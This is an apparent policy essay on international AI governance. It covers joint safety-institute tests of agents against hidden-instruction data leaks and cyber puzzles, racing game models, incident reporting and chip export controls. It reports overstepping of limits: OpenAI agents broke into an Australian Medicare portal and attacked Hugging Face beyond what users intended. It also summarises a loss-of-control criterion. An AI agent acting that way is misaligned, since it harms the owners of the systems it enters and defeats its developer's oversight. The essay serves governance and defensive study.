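Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN is fast or technically skilled enough to keep up with AI, and they point out that companies hold most of the data on what models can do and how they fail. They want governments to give the safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. They also say competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance. They wrote that in March 2026. Six months later, the two governments agreed on their dialogue and incident channel, but neither arrangement gives anyone access to a model.

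Chip supply has little influence on who can join these bodies. South Korea and the United States are in the network, and the Netherlands is represented through the EU. Taiwan is absent, but this matters little for testing because testers need access to models rather than control over chips. Kenya, which supplies no chips, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the network's third joint test and provided Kiswahili speakers.

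### The network's third joint test

The network's members had already held joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third was larger and tested AI agents. The network first published the third test's results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The results therefore describe models that are now well behind the best.

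*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the joint testing. Teams from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. The United States did not, although the testers used an American version of one set of tasks. The paper identifies the models only as A to F.

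Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models, the large closed Model A and the smaller open Model B, 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. The models used simulated tools, so no real money or data could move. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a request to post several tweets, one of which included a password.

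On average across languages, Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B about 23%. Model A passed about 57% in its best language, whereas the highest pass rates in the earlier test of ordinary conversation were around 99%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work its tools, so a failure did not always mean that it had done harm. In English, such failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks.

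The Canadian team found an example of this problem in Farsi. When the user's own request was harmless, both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. A government that looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the models were safer in Farsi. The team suspected that the models were simply worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, because the models' tools also failed more often in that language. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

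Britain led the cyber attack tests. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on puzzles in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The agents had ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles from a set called InterCode and 40 from a harder set, Cybench. In one series of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode but only 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of puzzles affected the results more than anything else the testers varied, including the choice of model. Two governments could therefore test the same model competently and reach very different conclusions about how dangerous it is.

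### Where the results disagreed

The network used two other AI models as judges to see whether they could replace human evaluators. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, they classified a user's request that an agent transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin Chinese, both judges were stricter than the humans. The human evaluators also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

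The national teams did not always report the same figures. Canada gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France gives 60%. The results for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, contain a more serious contradiction. In the detailed analysis, Model E's InterCode score fell by 39.1% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F was hardly affected. In the list of key findings, Model F is the one that got worse at high temperatures. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats this version. The detailed figures suggest that somebody swapped the two labels.

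Faults in the test environment also distorted the scores. One InterCode puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the agents' virtual machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

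The institutes were friendly and had the same instructions, and no country's pride was at stake in Model F's results. If Model F had been a Chinese company's best product and the testers had been American, Beijing could reasonably have objected to a summary that attributed another model's weakness to Model F. Outsiders can find the mistakes only because the network published so much detail, which is a good reason for rivals to share complete test records if they ever test together.

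In February 2026 the members agreed on principles for evaluations, including transparency and reproducible results, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They still had to discuss what information to share. Smaller tests have also continued. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes one in which Singapore and South Korea gave agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. The two countries found that an agent can complete its task and still mishandle data.

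### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Confidence-building measures rest on the idea that rivals are safer when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which this can be false. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

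A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as the team's own success when e is 0. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes the winner.

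Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. With two teams, their equations give these levels of safety, none of which can exceed 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both choose s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e).
- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

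When e = 1 and µ = 2, and two teams know nothing and are both fully safe, neither has a reason to reduce its safety. If one reduces it by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

The table shows how the risk of disaster changes once the teams learn more. The first two rows show invented pairs, and the last shows the average over every possible pair.

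| Capabilities | Nothing known | Only own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the close race, the second team could score 1.2 by dropping all precautions. The leader can then keep a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind, because 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. In the uneven race, the leader scores 0.5 even when it is completely safe, and the other team cannot reach that score. Public knowledge removes the danger from uneven races but makes close ones much more dangerous, and with these numbers the harm outweighs the benefit on average.

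Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases the more the teams know. Their own equations support a weaker claim, as other values of e and µ show:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nothing known | Only own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but governments usually have some idea of what their own laboratories can do, so they can choose only between the last two columns. In the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives an advantage, knowing the rival's capability is safer than guessing. A team that knows only that it is weak takes large risks, even though its rival may be just as weak.

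### When luck matters

In this model the higher score always wins, as if research involved no luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. In their version, state i, with performance kᵢ (capability minus safety), beats state j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If a state leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. The older model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

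Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, two states that learn they are equally capable have little reason to cut corners, because a small advantage probably will not decide the race. States that know only their own weakness are slower to stop cutting corners. Even above 6, secrecy may not help much. With the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% whether the rival's capability is public or not.

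Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest Soviet figures might have prevented the rush. But openness can also prompt a rival to speed up. The United States had not been hurrying its satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then sped up and launched its own satellite four months later.

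These cases show that information can push rivals in either direction, but they test the model only loosely. The danger in the missile race came mainly from having more missiles rather than from laboratories skipping precautions. The race to build the atomic bomb fits the model better. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the project ran its first test despite some remaining worry. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In that race, better knowledge of the rival would probably have made people more cautious.

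Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise once researchers know which efforts will succeed. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending rose sharply. Governments act on what they believe, so a claim that AI progress is fast and certain could make them less careful even if it were false. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues considered such claims about language models hype, a judgement that now looks wrong.

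*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This conflicts with the example above, in which the team far behind gave the leader no cause for concern. If a hostile state that is far behind would rather gamble on deploying unsafe technology, proof of how far behind it is may not calm it.

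Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, also examines a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides do better by keeping it. When winning is worth a great deal, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The two sides would therefore need a fairly good idea of who was ahead, and by how much, to know whether a bargain was possible.

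### Hazards and rankings

*Racing to the Precipice* warns about teams knowing who is ahead. Knowledge of hazards, such as how agents leak data or how to test for it, has a different effect in the paper's model. If both teams learn a technique that gives the same safety for half the loss of speed, the effect is the same as doubling µ. With enmity at 1 and µ rising from 1 to 2, the risk falls from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 67% to 42% if both capabilities are public. Because the benefit depends on both teams having the technique, a team has a reason to share it with its rival.

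Evidence of danger can also help by changing what governments fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states expect a disaster to harm them more, they choose the same level of safety or a higher one, whatever they know about each other. The International AI Safety Report could have this effect if leaders believed it. Its main limitation is that one of the two leading AI powers has stopped endorsing it.

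Information that helps people defend against a dangerous AI ability often also reveals how advanced the developer is. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose that American AI companies report dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, who would warn the people able to defend against them before the public found out. If a company reported that its model could break into power grids, the defenders would learn what to repair, but a rival government that received the same report would also learn how far the company had got. O'Brien and colleagues designed their system for one country, where this is less of a problem.

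The joint test avoided much of this difficulty by hiding the models' names and concentrating on methods. Readers learned that AI judges are too lenient and that faulty puzzles distort scores, but not which company's agent leaked the most data. Outsiders therefore could not use the results to decide which product to avoid. For rivals this seems a reasonable trade-off, at least at first, because they most need a shared way of measuring.

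The two governments can only partly hide who is ahead, because the large American lead in compute is public knowledge. If compute alone decided the race, both would know that the gap was wide. But China seems to believe that it can catch up, and shared test results showing that the best Chinese and American models are nearly level could make both governments hurry. If the United States were overestimating China, as it once overestimated Soviet missiles, sharing results could slow the race.

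China could work with the network on testing methods without joining it. The network's cyber tests used public puzzles and openly released models. If the network told a Chinese institute which models it had used, the institute could repeat the tests and send back its results. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its newest systems.

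## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and coordinated response

Governments can learn from joint tests what an AI system might do. When a system has already caused trouble abroad, someone also has to tell the affected country in time for it to act. A coordinated response is action that several states have agreed in advance to take together on an incident, and it cannot start until they know about it.

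Events in 2026 show how news of AI incidents spreads when no agreement exists. Early in the year, people used Grok, xAI's AI model, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal, and in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

### Who told whom about the Medicare portal

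Researchers look up statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on a separate portal. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on that portal. Reports that give the date as 18 June seem to use American time. The table mostly follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

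| Date | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Its own review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | Nobody at first | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cyber security team | A daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency | An alert after Services Australia confirmed the flaw |
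| 17 September | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services | A briefing from Services Australia's security chief |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers | Gallagher's team |
| 19 September | Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator | Others in the government |
| Late September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, at a press conference in New York |

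OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it by email. No one at Services Australia, a government agency, noticed the email for about a day and a half, and a weekend then passed before the team began to check the claim. The agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

The email was reasonably informative. It described what the agent had reached, reported no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Its main faults were when it was sent and the address it was sent to.

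Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. He said OpenAI had not gone to ministers because staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

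The delay seems to have done little harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". If the agent had taken patient records or left itself a way back in, Australia would have spent twelve weeks unaware of a serious breach.

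### Hugging Face and Grok

In the Hugging Face attack, the victim knew about the incident before the developer did. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Hugging Face's disclosure also helped Australia. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. One public report can therefore lead to the discovery of many other incidents, but only if the developer searches for them.

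Governments did not need to be notified about the Grok images, because they were circulating on the social network X. At the peak, users were producing about 6,700 an hour. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. All were dealing with the same feature from the same company, so they had good reason to pool evidence and agree on demands, but knowing about the problem was not enough to produce a unified response.

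### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive contamination. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The convention requires a state to notify others when radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and endanger people in another state. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the accident's severity at home does not matter. Governments use the seven-level scale for nuclear accidents, introduced four years after the convention, to inform the public, and a high rating does not create the duty to notify.

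The convention requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries at risk "forthwith". It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Further messages cover the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and any protective measures. The IAEA passes the information to other states and international organisations. Each party and the IAEA must name a contact point that is available at all hours. The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site or punish a state for failing to report, and it makes reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon optional.

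States have not always admitted to accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no other state reported an accident.

The contact points would carry over to AI most easily. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat unread. A published contact with someone on duty would have saved at least a day. The sequence of messages would also suit AI incidents, because a company can report the time and the affected system long before it understands the cause.

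The nuclear trigger, which depends on whether an incident crosses a border, would work poorly for AI. Most nuclear faults stay inside one country, so the border test filters out minor ones. An AI agent working online can reach a foreign server in seconds, so the same test would cover even trivial intrusions. An AI agreement would also need a test of how serious an incident is.

The biggest difference is that AI incidents are harder to detect independently, so a state that fails to report one is much less likely to be caught. Radiation reached the Swedish power station whether or not Moscow reported it, so Moscow could not stay silent for long. By contrast, Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

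The convention also depends on governments knowing what has happened at their own reactors and telling each other. In the Medicare case, a company wrote directly to a foreign agency, and Information Age's timeline includes no message from Washington to Canberra. No AI body has the IAEA's role of passing warnings to other governments. The network of AI institutes might take on that role, but China is not a member.

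### Thresholds for an international response

Gomez and colleagues, working in a research programme at Arcadia Impact, tried to define which AI incidents are serious enough for international action. They compared AI laws with rules for disease outbreaks, cyber attacks, banking and air accidents, then reduced 27 possible criteria to eight. An assessor applies the eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments should mobilise internationally, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

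Three kinds of incident escalate before anyone has proved harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. Existing rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. The EU AI Act covers events such as a death or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and California's SB 53 usually requires death, injury or property damage. The Medicare breach would probably not have met either standard.

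Gomez and colleagues published their criteria in April 2026, two months before the breach. The table applies them to it.

| Criterion | Medicare breach | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, by OpenAI's own account | Continue |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes | Continue |
| 3. Is there an immediate trigger? | No weapon or stolen weights, but loss of control is arguable | Continue, or escalate |
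| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Probably, with the Hugging Face attack | Assess the incidents together |
| 5a. Is there a recognised type of harm? | Minor harm at most | Continue |
| 5b. Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | No; officials rated the impact as low | Continue |
| 6. Does containing or responding to its spread need other countries? | Not for Medicare alone; yes if combined with Hugging Face | Continue, or escalate |
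| 7. Does permanent harm affect other countries? | No sign of it | Continue |
| 8. Was it a serious near miss that could recur elsewhere? | Arguable | Alert, or discard |

Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on which wording the assessor uses. The detailed criterion applies when a developer lacks a confirmed ability to "intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent, but did not know it needed to. In their summary, Gomez and colleagues describe the same trigger as a system that "has evaded the control of its frontier developer". The agent fits that description better, because OpenAI failed to notice it for eight weeks, and under that wording the incident would escalate at once.

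If the assessor continues, the result depends on whether the incidents are related, meaning that they share a root cause and fall within a set time window. The window is about 30 days for a shared model or infrastructure, 60 for a shared way of deploying AI, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The Hugging Face attack began 22 days after the Medicare breach, which is within even the shortest window. If both had the same root cause, confirmed harm in the United States and Australia would move them to "escalate" under the sixth criterion.

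However, the criteria do not specify whether the window is measured between the events or back from the day of the assessment. When OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September, the Hugging Face attack was about 60 days old, at the edge of the middle window. An assessor who counted back from that date might miss the connection because OpenAI had reported late.

On its own, the breach would lead to an alert at most. An alert requires that severe harm was close and that the problem could recur elsewhere. The first condition is doubtful here because the statistics portal was separate from the main Medicare system. The second is easier to meet, since Anthropic has also found that its agents hacked other organisations' websites.

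An alert seems about right for a breach that did so little damage. But nobody could have started this assessment before OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so the criteria would have given Australia at most about four more weeks' notice.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten other incidents and escalated five, including Grok. They explain the Grok result in two incompatible ways. One passage has the images passing the severity threshold when counted together, while another has them never reaching the "severe" level and escalating only because the harm crosses borders. The severity scale suits deaths and financial losses better than humiliation, and it does not weigh harm to children more heavily. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors might reach different results, which would be a serious problem if the assessors worked for rival governments.

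The criteria are also weak on military AI. The second criterion excludes no type of system, but the tests discard an Israeli targeting system because of a military exclusion, so it is unclear whether the criteria would cover the incidents most likely to start a conflict.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House doubt that governments will agree on binding AI rules until a crisis makes delay too damaging, so they want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used mainly in cooling. A complete American-led draft existed for years before enough governments were willing to adopt it.

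A prepared AI agreement would fix the main obligations and technical terms in advance. It would be modular, so governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it where possible. States could also agree on red lines that would trigger particular procedures if crossed. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, a duty to report the threat would take effect.

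Some preparations don't require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that AI institutes in allied countries form rapid-response teams and that companies set up emergency lines to governments.

Wilkinson and colleagues base these proposals on three crises. One was the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and powers to act, and all the major economies were suffering at once. Poorer countries had little influence over the new banking rules that followed, and they expect the same to happen to states that arrive unprepared after an AI crisis.

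The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice came too late. Technical experts shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain reorganised its response to cyber attacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure.

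COVID-19 showed that a good notification system can alert governments to a danger without making them act together. Gomez and colleagues consider the World Health Organization's notification rules, in force since 2007, the most mature in any field, yet governments argued about the origin of COVID-19, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want to prepare the response as well as the warning.

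Three crises are too few to show that prepared agreements work, particularly as the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. The Kigali Amendment is better evidence for drafting early, but its negotiators were dealing with a known group of gases. Nobody knows what an AI crisis will look like, so some of the prepared modules will probably be useless. The Medicare breach was too mild to overcome much political resistance. Its effect is more likely to be domestic, since it has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

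### False alarms, secrecy and blame

As with the US–China channel, too many minor alerts could lead officials to overlook a serious one. A high threshold reduces the number of alerts but delays serious ones, because the first evidence is usually incomplete.

Reporting in stages eases this problem. Under the EU's cyber security rules, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Health officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. If two of the answers are yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. Under either system, OpenAI's wish to understand more of the facts would not have justified a month's delay.

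The harm from a false alarm also varies. A mistaken warning about the Medicare portal would have left researchers without statistics for a few days, whereas shutting down a power grid unnecessarily could endanger people. The first notice should therefore state how confident the sender is, so that the recipient can choose a proportionate precaution.

Secrecy is partly justified, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw can help other attackers. While Services Australia was still investigating, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. But a government can delay a public announcement and still warn other governments confidentially, especially if they use the same software. Incidents on military networks are harder to report, because a state may not want to admit that an outside agent got into one. An AI agreement might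 have to make those reports optional, as the nuclear convention does for accidents involving weapons.

Fear of blame gives companies and governments a reason to delay reporting incidents. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from questions of liability, and Gomez and colleagues consider that separation essential to getting enough reports of near misses. Australia is considering whether OpenAI broke the law, and a company that expects prosecution may report less next time. Full immunity would be hard to defend to the people whose systems the agent entered. A government could instead treat prompt reporting as a reason for leniency and reserve the harshest penalties for concealment.

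It helps if states' duty to report incidents does not depend on fault, because a government could then report one without first admitting responsibility. The WHO's rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria for similar reasons. Other states may still accuse the government that reports, as the arguments about COVID-19 showed.

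### When the company knows first

Developers usually see the first signs of an AI incident but have the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting. The Medicare case supports their argument, because OpenAI knew about a breach of a government system for four weeks before the government did. The duty to report should also apply to victims, because they sometimes notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did.

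Australia is considering such a duty for cyber security incidents involving AI. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome the duty because it would set clear expectations. A country with less influence over foreign companies than Australia would depend more on the laws of the developer's home state. The United States therefore matters for notification mainly because it has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, rather than because of its position in chip supply.

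A reporting law cannot make a company disclose an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off when one uses the internet in an unintended way. It credits this system with letting it tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, though this is a single case and the account is the company's own. OpenAI is also searching about 50 petabytes of older data for incidents it missed, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, so governments may receive more notices about breaches that happened months ago.

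## Export-control coalitions of the chip-supplying states

An agreement on reporting AI incidents mainly needs the governments with authority over AI developers, while a limit on compute also needs those with authority over chip suppliers. When the United States tried on 7 October 2022 to stop China from buying or making advanced AI chips, it could do only part of this alone. The rest depended on the Netherlands and Japan, which took most of a year to act.

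### What Washington could stop alone

The October 2022 controls barred exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, as well as support from "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controls also affected foundries, toolmakers and allied states that their text does not name.

US export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. They also stopped American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research from supplying China's most advanced chip factories. The first version of the chip rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing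 performance.

TSMC is Taiwanese and could have made similar chips for a Chinese designer, but US law applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad, even one with no American parts, needs a US licence if it, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, results directly from certain American technology or software. Each version of the rule covers only specified destinations, buyers or uses.

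Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip with American software and orders ten thousand from TSMC. TSMC would need a licence from Washington, even though neither company is American and the chips would go straight from Taiwan to China. The rule applies because TSMC's factory uses American machines, the chip is above the threshold and the buyer is in China. TSMC has good reason to apply, because it could lose American machines, software and customers such as Nvidia if it broke the rule. When the United States used an earlier version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended its shipments that September.

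### Why the toolmakers' governments had to act

The 2022 controls did not extend this rule to foreign chip-making machines in general. A machine from ASML or its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron came under US law mainly if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers but concluded that it could still ship most of its machines from the Netherlands.

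The number of governments that must cooperate on an export control depends on the stage of production. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so the Dutch government could keep them out of China by itself, and it has done so since 2019 under American pressure. In etching and deposition, which carve and build up the layers of a chip, Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. If the American firms left the Chinese market and Tokyo Electron stayed, it could take over many of their orders. China would still get machines, and the American firms would lose money.

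Washington later claimed more authority over foreign-made machines. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold for American content from 25% to zero for two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when bound for advanced Chinese factories. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to many chip-making machines but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption suggests that Washington valued allied cooperation more than broader legal authority. Dutch customs officers can stop a machine at the border, whereas American officials can only punish ASML afterwards. Toolmakers that fear American law also have a reason to replace their American parts.

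### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to

The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it, so outsiders have to infer its terms from public statements and the rules that followed.

| Government | What it wanted | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allied controls that matched its own | Separate national rules, with later dates and some gaps |
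| Netherlands | Its own decisions, case by case, and continued sales of older machines | Licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines from 1 September 2023 |
| Japan | Rules that did not single out a country | Licences for 23 types of equipment from 23 July 2023 |

Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, and print through a thin layer of water. The Dutch rules covered the 2000i model and its successors but left out the 1970i and 1980i. Japan's list was broader and included machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection. Japan had simpler procedures for exports to 42 countries and territories, not including China.

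Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, justified the controls by citing undesirable military uses, strategic dependence and the need to keep Dutch technological leadership. Her successor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, wrote more directly that China was seeking foreign expertise to become self-sufficient in military technology. The South China Morning Post's *Dutch government says China seeks military advantage from ASML tools* reports his statement and links this fear to the refusal of some ASML licences.

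The Japanese rules took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven. Chinese purchases rose during this period and afterwards. The table combines figures from SEMI, the industry's trade association, with ASML's annual reports, whose sales figures include servicing.

| Year | Sales of chip-making machines in China | Share of world sales | ASML's sales to China |
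|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 34% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% | €10.2 billion |

Tokyo Electron's dependence on China also grew, from about a quarter of its sales in the year to March 2023 to over 40% the following year. Chinese factories had reason to stock up before the rules tightened, but ASML attributed much of its 2023 increase to old orders for machines that make less advanced chips, which it could fill because other customers had delayed theirs. The sales totals are not enough to separate these causes or to conclude that the controls failed for advanced chipmaking. But they show that the allies gave up much less trade than "alignment" suggests, which probably made it easier to get their consent.

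### The gaps that remained

The Netherlands took over export licensing of ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines in September 2024. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* describes this as the same rules under a different regulator, since the United States already blocked these sales. The change still mattered to the Dutch because one of their own ministries now decided what a Dutch company could export.

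Servicing was harder to settle. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a supplier can weaken a factory years after delivery by withholding them. Techzine reports that earlier Dutch governments had departed from American policy several times to give ASML more freedom to maintain and repair machines in China.

The dispute returned in 2026 with the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create ways to pressure partner countries into following American export controls, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, shared the American concern about military users but objected to "cooperation by force". He also worried about limits on servicing machines that China already owns, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports. He was objecting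 as much to American control over Dutch export decisions as to the limits on ASML's sales. A government that has lost control of its own export licences cannot offer or withhold them when negotiating an AI agreement.

### The power of states at the centre of a network

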